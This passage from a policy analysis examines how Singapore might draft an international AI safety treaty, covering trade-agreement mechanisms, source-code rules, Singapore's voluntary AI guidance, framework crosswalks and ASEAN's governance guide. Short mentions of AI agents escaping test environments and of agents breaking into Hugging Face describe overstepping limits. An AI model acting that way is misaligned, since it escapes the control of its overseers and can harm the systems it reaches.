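This resembles DEPA's existing duty to keep laws against online fraud. It would supply the domestic reports that any warning channel between governments needs, though it would not require governments to share information with each other. Every member would have to approve the amendment, so the agreement becomes harder to change as more countries join. China would also have a veto if it joined.

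Another way is for governments to recognise each other's tests. DEPA lists mutual recognition among possible forms of cooperation but requires none of them. Suppose a Singaporean company wants to sell Korean hospitals an AI system that decides which patients a doctor should see first. Under a recognition agreement, an approved laboratory in Singapore would test the system by a method both governments had accepted, perhaps based on AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. The Korean regulator would accept the result without repeating the test. This would save the company months, giving it a reason to take a test that no law in Singapore required.

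Mutual recognition would first require laboratories in both countries to get similar results, but the two countries' safety institutes got quite different ones in their joint test of AI agents. It would also do little about the most dangerous systems, which developers use internally before selling them.

The third way is to refer to an outside standard. DEPA's members could copy the rule on electronic invoices into the AI article, requiring each government to base its AI testing rules on international standards where they exist. Engineers could then update the standard without reopening the treaty. The UN model law on electronic transactions is a similar precedent. If the UN adopted a model law on AI incidents, members could first promise to endeavour to adopt it, then make adoption binding once enough of them had tried the law.

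The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade already requires the United States and China to base technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A good international standard for AI in cars or medical devices could therefore carry some legal weight in both countries without a new treaty. But the duty applies only if a government chooses to regulate, and it is poorly suited to chatbots used over the internet, which are hard to classify as goods.

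### Exceptions for security and business secrets

An incident-reporting duty in DEPA would be subject to the agreement's general exceptions. A member doesn't have to hand over information if "it determines" that disclosure would be "contrary to its essential security interests", so the government that wants to keep the secret makes the judgement. Another article protects information whose disclosure would harm the legitimate commercial interests of particular companies.

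Together these exceptions would reassure both delegations in the invented negotiation, where the Americans worried about company methods and the Chinese about inspections. But they would also excuse either government from reporting almost any serious incident at a leading laboratory. Drafters would need to add that the exceptions do not cover a few basic facts, such as whether the system is still running and which networks it has reached.

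#### When an auditor wants the code

Many digital trade agreements bar governments from demanding a company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling software in their country. American negotiators promoted these bans to keep governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. Singapore accepted one in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 2018 trade pact among 11 countries. That ban covers mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, also protects algorithms but lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection.

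DEPA has no article on source code. Its closest equivalent concerns products that use cryptography. Under that clause, a government may not make a manufacturer or supplier give up proprietary information about the cryptography in a product as a condition of selling it. The examples include "a private key or other secret parameter, algorithm specification or other design detail". The clause has three main exceptions:

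- A government can set requirements for access to networks that it owns or controls.
- Financial regulators can use their powers to supervise, investigate and examine banks and markets.
- Police can follow legal procedures to make a company hand over unencrypted messages if the company controls the encryption.

The clause was one of the four that created no obligations in the 2020 text, but it shows how such rules could affect AI verification. Suppose a treaty relied on chips that sign digital statements about the computations they run. Inspectors could check a signature with a public key, which the clause does not protect. To find out whether somebody could steal a chip's private key and forge statements, they would have to see how the manufacturer protects the key. Under the clause, a government could not require the manufacturer to disclose this as a condition of sale. None of the exceptions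 covers AI inspectors, but the one for financial regulators would be a good model for a new exception that does.

EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, argues that source-code bans obstruct oversight of software and algorithms even when exceptions allow access in theory. The seriousness of the conflict depends mostly on when the regulator asks for access. After an accident, an exception for investigations should be enough. A regulator that wanted to examine every powerful model before its release would be in a weaker position, because the examination would be a condition of sale, and company lawyers would argue that a routine audit is not a specific investigation.

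The bans may also not cover what auditors need most. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and these may not count as source code. Auditors also want training logs and interviews with staff. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code rules at the WTO, saying that governments needed room to regulate technology companies. An AI treaty could settle the matter with one sentence stating that no trade agreement among its members prevents an authorised safety audit.

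### Which AI duties belong in a trade agreement

Trade law is best at rules for products that cross borders. It could require a government to publish its AI rules in advance, accept another member's tests, name an official whom other governments can contact, and keep a law on reporting incidents. DEPA already requires members to publish laws on the subjects it covers and to name contact points, so some of this would add only a few lines to an agreement. A government that broke such a duty would impose costs on identifiable companies, which would complain, and other members could estimate those costs.

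DEPA may not cover limits on training, because it applies to government measures that affect trade in the digital economy, and a company that trains a model in its own data centre for its own researchers may not be trading anything. The agreement is even less suited to military AI, because it excludes services that governments supply in the exercise of their authority and nearly all information they hold. An army's targeting software would therefore fall outside it even without the security exception.

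The remedies would not work for these duties either. DEPA allows 60 days for consultations, about a month to appoint three arbitrators, and six months for their final report. The losing government may then get up to 15 months to comply. The winner can suspend trade benefits only after that, and only benefits of equivalent value. If a country secretly trained a model far above an agreed limit, the other members might have to wait two years before they could raise a tariff.

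## Would a text drafted by Singapore be voluntary, like its rules at home?

In Singapore's trade agreements, it and its partners mostly agree to try to promote good AI practice, and Singapore asks much the same of companies at home. It has no general AI law. It relies on existing laws, which cover harms such as fraud regardless of the tool used, and on voluntary guidance. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Harjani, 2025) contrasts this with the European Union, which passed a single AI law in 2024, and with China, which has a range of narrower rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content. An American or Chinese negotiator might therefore expect a treaty drafted by Singapore to be voluntary too.

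### The guidance

| Year | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2020 | Model AI Governance Framework | Companies that use AI to make or support decisions |
| 2022 | AI Verify | Testing AI systems against 11 principles |
| 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images and other content |
| 2026 | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Systems that plan and act on their own |

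The original Model Framework helps companies decide how closely a person should supervise an AI system. They weigh how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. A shop can let software recommend shoes with no supervision, because a bad recommendation does little harm. For a medical diagnosis, the software should only offer suggestions and a doctor should decide. Between those extremes, a person can monitor the system and take over when something looks wrong.

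The generative-AI version has nine dimensions, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. One of them is incident reporting, which Singapore's ministers proposed to other countries more than two years after it appeared in the guidance. Mondaq reported that IMDA described the 2026 version as the world's first governance framework for AI agents. It covers organisational governance, technical safeguards, human oversight and help for end users, according to Conventus Law.

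AI Verify combines software tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with questions about how a company works. For example, a bank that uses AI to approve loans could test whether the system wrongly rejects women more often than men. Software cannot measure accountability, so the bank would show documents naming who is responsible for the system. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so if the test finds that the system wrongly rejects 9% of women and 5% of men, the bank decides whether that gap is acceptable.

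### Why officials prefer guidance to law

In February 2026 a member of parliament, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. Indonesia and Malaysia had recently blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. The reply has some merit, because a law requiring watermarks does little good if users can easily remove them.

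Officials also worry about timing. Prime Minister Wong told a law forum in May that people could get hurt if the law moved too slowly, but that moving too quickly could stifle innovation, according to Xinhua's *Singapore PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Gan made a similar case at Davos in 2025, defending a "very light touch in terms of regulation" as a way to stay flexible, Harjani wrote.

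Singapore's government asks frontier developers for information and access to their models but does not require them to provide it, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, justified this in October 2026 by saying that access alone doesn't give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less.

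That argument depends on Singapore's size. A developer that disliked a rule in a market of six million people could release its products there late, or not at all, but it could hardly abandon both the American and Chinese markets. A treaty that both powers joined would therefore remove much of Singapore's reason for keeping rules voluntary. The ministry's point about immature tests would still apply, because a treaty cannot require developers to use reliable tests that do not yet exist.

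### Where Singapore has passed laws

Singapore does legislate when officials can identify a specific harm and someone able to prevent it. A 2024 law bans online election advertising that contains digitally generated or altered content realistically showing a candidate saying or doing something that did not happen. The ban applies from the start of the official election period until polls close. A social media company that ignores an order to take such material down faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

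Another law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025, created a civil wrong called "inauthentic material abuse", which covers material made with generative AI, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026). People can sue if someone puts their face into a fake video. Singapore's ban on child abuse material also covers AI-generated images, because it applies whether or not the material involved an actual child.

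The most useful precedent for a treaty drafter is a law on data centres that parliament passed on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reported that data centres will need a licence if their average annual revenue from users in Singapore is at least S$100 million or their operations require at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity. About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres meet at least one of these conditions. IMDA can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. Under changes to the Cybersecurity Act, most major data centres will also have to report cyber incidents.

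Singaporean officials therefore know how to write a rule with a numerical threshold, a duty to report and a penalty. But this rule concerns the security and reliability of data centres. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment while the data centre and its network were working normally, the operator might not have to report it.

Singapore has not yet filled that gap. In October, Teo told parliament that the government was still studying whether its channels for reporting cyber incidents could identify those involving AI, and whether it needed new reporting arrangements. So Singapore has asked other countries to agree on AI incident reporting before it has passed a general reporting duty of its own.

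### Is the approach too weak?

Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, doubted that existing laws and voluntary guidelines were enough for the riskier uses of AI. He argued that the governance debate had focused on unintentional bias and neglected people who deliberately misuse or manipulate AI systems. For example, an attacker might fool the face recognition system that controls entry to a building. He thought it unlikely that Singapore could remain as relaxed about regulation as its reputation suggested.

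Members of parliament have pressed for firmer rules too. In May 2026 Cai asked about strict liability for harm caused by language models (MDDI, 2026), which would make a developer pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable precautions. In July another member, Alex Yeo, asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those on employment. Under the Model Framework, a job applicant rejected by software cannot force the employer to have a person review the application.

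Companies have also had a say in these rules. IMDA consulted them while developing AI Verify, its voluntary test. Consultation is a good way to find out which tests are practical, but it also gives companies a chance to steer the guidance away from expensive requirements. Some members of parliament had the opposite worry about the data centre law and asked whether it would send investment to other countries in the region.

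The government replies that it starts with guidance but may go further. Its updated AI strategy promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", a phrase Yeo quoted in the question recorded by MDDI (2026). For essential services and other high-risk uses, Teo said in October, the government was studying more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, and stronger regulatory oversight. She had written in September that AI would eventually need something like civil aviation's safety regime, with its thousands of standards and regulations, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Such measures would go well beyond a light touch, but the critics' complaint will stand until the government introduces a law.

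### How a crosswalk works

Singapore has focused much of its technical diplomacy on crosswalks between its own AI frameworks and those of other countries. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published one between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help an organisation meet the criteria of the other.

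A second version covers generative AI. It matches NIST's suggested actions to numbered checks in AI Verify, and NIST (2025) lists these among the first pairs:

| NIST action | What NIST suggests | Matching AI Verify checks |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.1-001 | Develop and use generative AI in line with applicable laws, including those on privacy and copyright | Data Governance 8.3.1 |
| GV-1.2-001 | Have policies for documenting where training data and generated data came from | Include Transparency 1.1.1 and 1.1.6 |

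Suppose a Singaporean company wants to sell a customer service chatbot to an American insurer. The insurer follows NIST's guide and asks how the company documents its training data. Using the second row, the company can find the relevant records it already prepared for AI Verify's transparency checks. It can send those instead of starting again, although the insurer may decide they are not detailed enough.

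The match in the first row hides a difference in copyright law. Singapore has an explicit exception that lets companies copy works they have lawfully accessed to analyse them by computer. The United States has no equally explicit exception, and copyright holders there have sued several AI developers over training data. A company could follow the law in Singapore, as this row suggests, and still be sued in the United States over the same data.

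Human oversight would be another natural match. In its main framework, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and human agency and oversight is one of AI Verify's principles. But neither framework limits how many automated decisions one employee can review, so a company could meet both whether that employee reviews 50 a day or 5,000.

### What the American and Chinese mappings prove

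The 2023 crosswalk was the first that either Singapore or the United States had completed with another government, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023). The two governments announced it in Washington at the first meeting of a dialogue on critical and emerging technologies, which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, co-chaired. They also planned an AI Governance Group to exchange information.

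In June 2024 the United States and Singapore published shared principles on AI, in which they recognised a common interest in testing and in standards such as transparency, fairness and security. MDDI's *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also set out the plan for a generative-AI crosswalk. NIST's version of the crosswalk is dated May 2025, four months after Trump returned to office, so the work survived a change of administration, probably because a crosswalk takes little effort and commits neither government to anything.

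MDDI said that the first crosswalk had made the two frameworks "interoperable", which somewhat overstates what a crosswalk does. It shows that officials from both sides could agree on which terms correspond, and it can help testers find tests worth comparing. It does not require either government to accept the other's test results, or any company to run a test. NIST had also mapped its framework to the European Union's AI law while that law was still a proposal. A company that follows NIST's framework must still obey the law in Europe, and the mapping gives it no defence if it breaks that law.

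IMDA completed its mapping with CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, by November 2026, according to an IMDA factsheet cited by The Straits Times. Wong and Premier Li welcomed the mapping when they met in Beijing that month. The newspaper's report does not list any matched provisions, so it does not show how much the two institutions' frameworks have in common.

Matching CAICT's framework would also not necessarily mean matching China's binding rules, many of which come from the Cyberspace Administration. The agency's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". AI Verify has a safety principle too, but a Chinese tester might fail a chatbot for a political answer that a Singaporean tester would ignore. A table could match the two safety entries even though the tests measure different things.

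A direct comparison by American and Chinese experts would be better than using Singapore's two mappings to infer how the American and Chinese frameworks match. Such inferences would work only if both mappings used the same Singaporean document. The American mapping used AI Verify, but for the Chinese one The Straits Times refers only to IMDA's and CAICT's "respective AI governance frameworks". Even with the same document, errors could add up. If an American provision matches the first half of a Singaporean check and a Chinese provision matches the second half, the two provisions may have nothing in common. Singapore's tables could still give the experts a list of terms to start with.

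### What Singapore has asked other countries to do

The best evidence against a purely voluntary draft is what Singapore's leaders have supported abroad. On 21 September 2026, Wong was one of 22 leaders who backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finnish President Alexander Stubb, who published the call, had initiated it with Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States or China.

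The call has three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
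- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the call as seeking binding international oversight, but the call does not contain the word "binding". It describes testing as mandatory but addresses that request to companies and does not specify who would compel them. It also creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

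The call is in some tension with Singapore's policy at home. Wong endorsed mandatory testing and sufficient access for evaluators, and 15 days later Teo defended Singapore's decision not to require access to models. These positions are compatible if Singapore wants many countries to impose such requirements together, so that companies cannot simply avoid the strictest country. Consistent with that reading, Wong said that AI's risks cross borders and that effective safeguards would need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The difference could also arise because endorsing a call is much easier than enforcing a rule.

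#### Tan's proposals

On 24 September, minister Tan Kiat How was more specific about what countries could agree on, speaking at a forum organised by Business China, a non-profit that promotes ties between Singapore and China. He wanted countries to measure AI capabilities more consistently, especially the ability to help with cyber operations or biological research, or to act independently. He also wanted them to agree on when a test result should trigger extra safeguards, The Straits Times reported.

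Those safeguards could include restricting access to dangerous capabilities, limiting the tools a model can use, keeping logs, and making sure operators can intervene. His third proposal was for agreements on reporting incidents.

Tan proposed no numerical threshold or penalty, and said the point was "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". A treaty could allow for this by specifying the result and letting each government choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require governments to keep any model above an agreed level of hacking ability from reaching the open internet during tests. One government might do this through licences and another through criminal law.

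#### A convention, or a pilot first?

Two days later, foreign minister Balakrishnan asked the UN General Assembly to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested that an international institution might perform some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies how states use nuclear material. Afterwards he told journalists it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

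A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions, leaving harder commitments for later agreements called protocols. It is legally binding but may require little of its members at first. The 1992 UN climate convention requires members to report their greenhouse gas emissions but sets no binding limit on any country. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added limits for industrial countries, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The method worked much better for the ozone layer. Governments adopted a convention in 1985 and a protocol to cut ozone-damaging chemicals two years later, and every UN member eventually ratified both.

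Wong proposed something smaller on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission hosted by Stubb and Støre. He suggested starting with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, before anyone built "an elaborate new international architecture", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The scheme would include near misses, as aviation reporting does. Wong's proposal does not contradict Balakrishnan's, because it leaves room for a wider framework later, but it makes a treaty less urgent.

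### A Singaporean draft in outline

Singapore would probably write a binding treaty with mostly light duties. Its officials like to test a rule before enforcing it, and Singapore has no strict AI law to copy. But it is not generally averse to binding treaties, since its delegation argued for one on mediation and Singaporeans have chaired negotiations that produced others.

Singapore has not published a draft AI treaty, so the outline below is inferred from its ministers' proposals, the call Wong endorsed, and its domestic laws.

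| Part | Likely content | Likely force |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | People remain in control of AI systems and accountable for them | Shared statement |
| Contacts | Each state names an office to receive warnings | Binding |
| Incident reports | Common categories and a standard template | Voluntary in a pilot, binding later |
| Testing | Comparable tests for cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities, with crosswalks in an annex | Duty to try |
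| Thresholds | States consult when a system crosses an agreed level | Binding duty to consult; each state chooses its safeguards |
| Review | A fixed date to consider stricter protocols | Binding duty to meet |

The outline contains no limit on training, no inspections and no fines. Balakrishnan's reference to the atomic energy agency suggests that Singapore would consider verification, but a first draft would probably leave it to a protocol. The first tests might cover cyber misuse. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, told the forum where Tan spoke that criminals using capable models were probably a worse danger today than AI systems escaping control.

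In a draft of this kind, the invented clause on incidents might read:

> Each party shall name an office to receive reports of AI incidents and shall endeavour to report serious incidents to the other parties within 72 hours.

Anyone could check compliance with the first duty by looking at a list of offices. The second is a best-endeavours clause, which negotiators could strengthen after a successful pilot by deleting "endeavour to".

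Washington would probably resist even that. At a cyber conference in Singapore on 13 October, US national cyber director Sean Cairncross said that new cybersecurity problems could not be handed to slow-moving international institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the same conference that ad hoc arrangements would not be enough for sharing incident reports. A Singaporean drafter would have to satisfy both the US government and the UN, which is another reason to expect firm duties on procedure but soft ones on substance.

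Wong's pilot could start without the United States or China. He pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI models also see serious failures and near misses, so a Singaporean bank or an Australian agency could file a report without waiting for the developer. But participants would learn little about accidents inside American and Chinese laboratories until the developers there joined.

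## How far has ASEAN taken up Singapore's approach?

Singapore led the drafting of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a set of voluntary recommendations for companies and governments. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. All ten ASEAN members at the time accepted it. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN as its eleventh member in October 2025.

IMDA began the project in August 2022, and it took 18 months. IMDA described the process in its entry for a UN technology prize, published by ITU as *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. According to the entry, Singapore led the work, and the contributors included the United States, China and the European Union, along with many companies and trade associations. IMDA also drew on American and Chinese documents, including NIST's risk management playbook and China's White Paper on Trustworthy AI.

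American and Chinese officials were consulted on the same Singaporean project, which is useful experience for a bridge state. But they commented as outside partners on a guide that would not apply to their own governments, so they had little reason to fight over it.

### What the guide recommends

The guide covers what ASEAN (2024) calls traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, in commercial and non-military uses. It has seven principles:

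- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

Under the first of these, for example, an online shop should tell customers that it uses their past purchases to choose what to show them.

As in Singapore's Model Framework, companies weigh the likelihood and severity of harm to decide how closely a person should supervise an AI system.

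The proposals for governments are mostly about promoting AI. The five national proposals are to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, encourage businesses to use governance tools, and teach the public about AI's effects. None requires a new law. The three regional proposals are to set up a working group on AI governance, adapt the guide to generative AI, and collect examples of companies using it. ASEAN has since done at least the first two.

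### What came from Singapore's framework

Much of the guide comes from the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published in 2020.

| Subject | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Internal governance, human involvement, operations, communication | The same four, described in almost the same words |
| Principles | Two | Seven |
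| Human involvement | Three approaches and a chart of probability against severity | The same, plus three levels of risk |
| Differences between countries | Consider local norms, such as whether gaming advertisements are acceptable | Consider local norms and differences in digital maturity |
| Advice to governments | None as a separate part | Five national and three regional proposals |

Some passages in the ASEAN guide are almost unchanged from Singapore's text. Both say that keeping a person in the loop would be "unfeasible" in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless cars, though ASEAN moved this warning from a footnote into the main text. Three of the guide's six case studies are also from Singapore, two of them from its government.

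ASEAN's new risk levels are less successful. A system is minimal risk if harm is both unlikely and mild, and high risk if harm is severe, likely or both. These two definitions cover all four boxes in the chart, leaving none for medium risk.

Suppose a supermarket's website keeps recommending food that its customers do not want. The harm is likely but trivial. Under Singapore's framework, which uses a very similar example, no person needs to supervise the system because the harm is so mild. Under a literal reading of ASEAN's definition, the same system is a high risk that people should tightly control. Yet ASEAN's guide also gives product recommendations as an example of something AI can do without supervision.

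A company can ignore the contradiction and use common sense, but in a treaty the risk level might decide whether a developer could release a model, so lawyers would argue about the contradiction for months.

### The European alternative

While IMDA was working on the guide, the EU was promoting a stricter model. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU had sent officials to talk to at least ten Asian governments, including Singapore and the Philippines, hoping they would follow its lead on AI rules. The response was lukewarm, and officials in Singapore and the Philippines worried that acting too quickly could stifle innovation.

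That October, Reuters described a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide, which officials had sent to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. It contained a request that companies consider cultural differences but, unlike the EU's planned law, did not list any unacceptable uses of AI. Technology executives liked the draft because it would not add much to their compliance costs. An IBM executive was pleased that it was close to NIST's framework.

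Business groups liked the final version too. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised the guide's "light-touch, risk-based approach" and contrasted it with the EU's. The council was not a detached judge, since IMDA lists it among the contributors. ASEAN (2024) also called the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs made a better argument on Privacy World for a voluntary guide: many of the region's markets were still at an early stage of digital development. A government with no AI specialists cannot enforce a complicated AI law.

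### Generative AI, with frontier risks left for later

ASEAN expanded the guide in January 2025 to cover generative AI. The new recommendations follow the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, including incident reporting. So ASEAN's ten governments had accepted incident reporting as good practice more than a year before Singapore's ministers asked the rest of the world to agree on it.

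The 2024 guide listed six risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and false information. The new edition also discusses the dangers of the most advanced models, though The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) noted that the technology was not yet widespread in the region. ASEAN (2025) put these dangers under the heading "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

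### The safety network in Kuala Lumpur

Malaysia, not Singapore, is leading ASEAN's next project, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating the network on 26 October 2025. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and had made the network one of its economic priorities, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

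The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. It is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left ministers to settle its funding and working arrangements. Its mandate does not allow it to inspect developers or demand reports.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that the office would probably open in early 2026. That January, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was still describing the network's work in the future tense, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). By late November, neither Malaysia nor ASEAN appeared to have announced that the office had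 opened or who would pay for it.

Malaysia's leadership is a good sign for Singapore's approach because another government wants to put political effort into it. It also means that Singapore does not control the body that would most naturally use its testers, who are the most experienced in the region.

### Who uses the guide?

ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called the guide a "baseline standard" in his *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*. But neither ASEAN nor IMDA appears to have published a count of the companies that follow it.

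The most recent evidence comes from banks. In November 2026, the ASEAN Banking Council approved the next phase of a project to develop a regional baseline for AI governance, because differing national rules could make it harder for banks to use the same AI systems across borders. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reported that the plan would align with ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which the guide had proposed. The banks evidently find the working group useful, but they still need a common baseline almost three years after ASEAN adopted one, which suggests that the guide has not brought national rules very close together.

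Some governments would struggle to apply the guide even if they wanted to. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that an ASEAN Foundation study found uneven digital maturity and institutional capacity across the region. The foundation's director, Piti Srisangnam, said that AI use was growing faster than "our systems' ability to guide it".

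### Vietnam chose a law

Vietnam accepted the voluntary guide in 2024 and passed Southeast Asia's first dedicated AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the guide, the law has three levels of risk, but its levels have legal consequences. High-risk systems must pass an assessment before anyone uses them. Vietnam also defined medium risk differently, to cover systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI.

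Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to deal with serious incidents and report them to the authorities. This puts Vietnam closer than Singapore to having the domestic reports that the hypothetical treaty clause would need. It is too early to know how well the law works, because systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are in health, education or finance.

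Other members have also considered binding rules. In 2025, Thai officials consulted the public on principles for an AI law, and Malaysia's government was preparing an AI governance bill. In January 2024, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives told Reuters that the Philippines would propose a legal framework on AI for the whole of ASEAN when it chaired the group in 2026. The Philippines does not appear to have secured that framework, and its year as chair is nearly over.

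The guide explicitly leaves room for national laws, so these moves are not a rejection of Singapore's approach. But Singapore can no longer assume that its neighbours want voluntary rules. If it drafted a regional position for AI treaty talks, Vietnam might well ask for firmer rules.

### What Singapore can do as chair in 2027

ASEAN's chair sets the year's priorities, runs the main meetings, proposes wording for joint statements and issues a chairman's statement after each summit. The contents list of the October 2025 statement includes subjects from security to smart cities (ASEAN, 2025). The smart cities network on that list is a voluntary project that began in 2018, when Singapore was last chair, so such a project can outlast the chairmanship that started it.

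ASEAN decides by consensus, so Singapore cannot overrule another member. Any member, including the chair, can block wording in a text, but none can impose it. In 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué for the first time in their 45-year history. The Philippines and Vietnam wanted it to mention disputes in the South China Sea, and Cambodia, which was chair that year, refused.

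ASEAN's charter lets some members go ahead with economic commitments while others wait, provided all members agree to this. Singapore could take the same approach to Wong's incident-reporting pilot, starting with the members that already have someone to receive a report.

Singapore's stated priorities for its year as ASEAN chair are more commercial than safety-focused. In June 2026, Josephine Teo said that Singapore would use the year to help small businesses, workers and governments use AI better, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). She also promised more investment in shared language models and governance toolkits. She spoke before the Hugging Face break-in and Singapore's proposals at the UN, so safety may become a higher priority.

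#### Hosting both powers

The chair also hosts ASEAN's annual summits with the United States and with China, and the East Asia Summit, which includes both. China usually sends its premier, and American presidents have often stayed away. These summits tend to produce cautious statements. IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* reported that at a summit in Manila in November 2026, India and ASEAN promised to promote responsible AI in disaster management, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations".

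The United States has already met ASEAN in Singapore to discuss AI. On 20 May 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, hosted the first ASEAN–US AI Ministers Roundtable during a technology conference there. VietnamPlus (2026) reported that he presented Pax Silica to ASEAN's digital ministers and that the group discussed how an American AI export programme could help members develop their AI policies.

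The scientists working on the second Singapore Consensus report finished their meeting in Singapore the day before the roundtable. No American federal agency is listed among the report's contributors. The location had little to do with that absence, since the US government sent an official to Singapore that week to talk about supply chains and exports. A Chinese official could reasonably see the roundtable as a sales meeting, and Singapore would need to host something similar with China to look even-handed.

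ASEAN could not speak for the region in a contest between the American and Chinese AI groupings, because its members have joined different ones. Singapore's digital ministry said in September that ASEAN had no position on either, CNA reported.

### Small states at the UN

Singapore also has a following well beyond Southeast Asia. In 1992, it founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that now includes 108 countries, more than half of the UN's members. Its members exchange views and support each other's candidates, but they do not vote as a bloc.

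In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook for the forum's members. The playbook collects small countries' experience of developing and governing AI with few specialists and little money. Rwanda was a sensible partner because many members have more in common with it than with a city as rich as Singapore.

The forum would help most if a Singaporean wanted to chair UN talks on AI, since a candidate needs support from many governments. It could also help the chair find out early which duties poorer countries could not afford. It would do little to win over Washington or Beijing, because neither is a member.

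### Skill or low ambition?

The ten governments that accepted the ASEAN guide included wealthy Singapore, the communist one-party states of Vietnam and Laos, Brunei's absolute monarchy, and Myanmar's military regime, which is at war with much of its own population. IMDA found language that suited all of them, took comments from rival powers and large companies, and finished in a year and a half, while many regional projects fail at an earlier stage.

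IMDA left almost everything that might have caused a serious dispute out of the ASEAN guide. The guide does not cover military AI, ban anything or override national law. Governments could accept the text and ignore any recommendation they disliked. The confused definition of medium risk may have survived because officials check wording less carefully when nobody will enforce it.

The guide is therefore good evidence that Singapore could draft the principles of an AI treaty, but its evidence that Singapore could also draft the duties is weak. An agreed ASEAN definition of a serious incident would be a much better test, especially now that Vietnamese law contains one and Vietnam's neighbours would have to decide whether they could accept it.

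## How do chip controls and relocated Chinese firms strain Singapore's neutrality?

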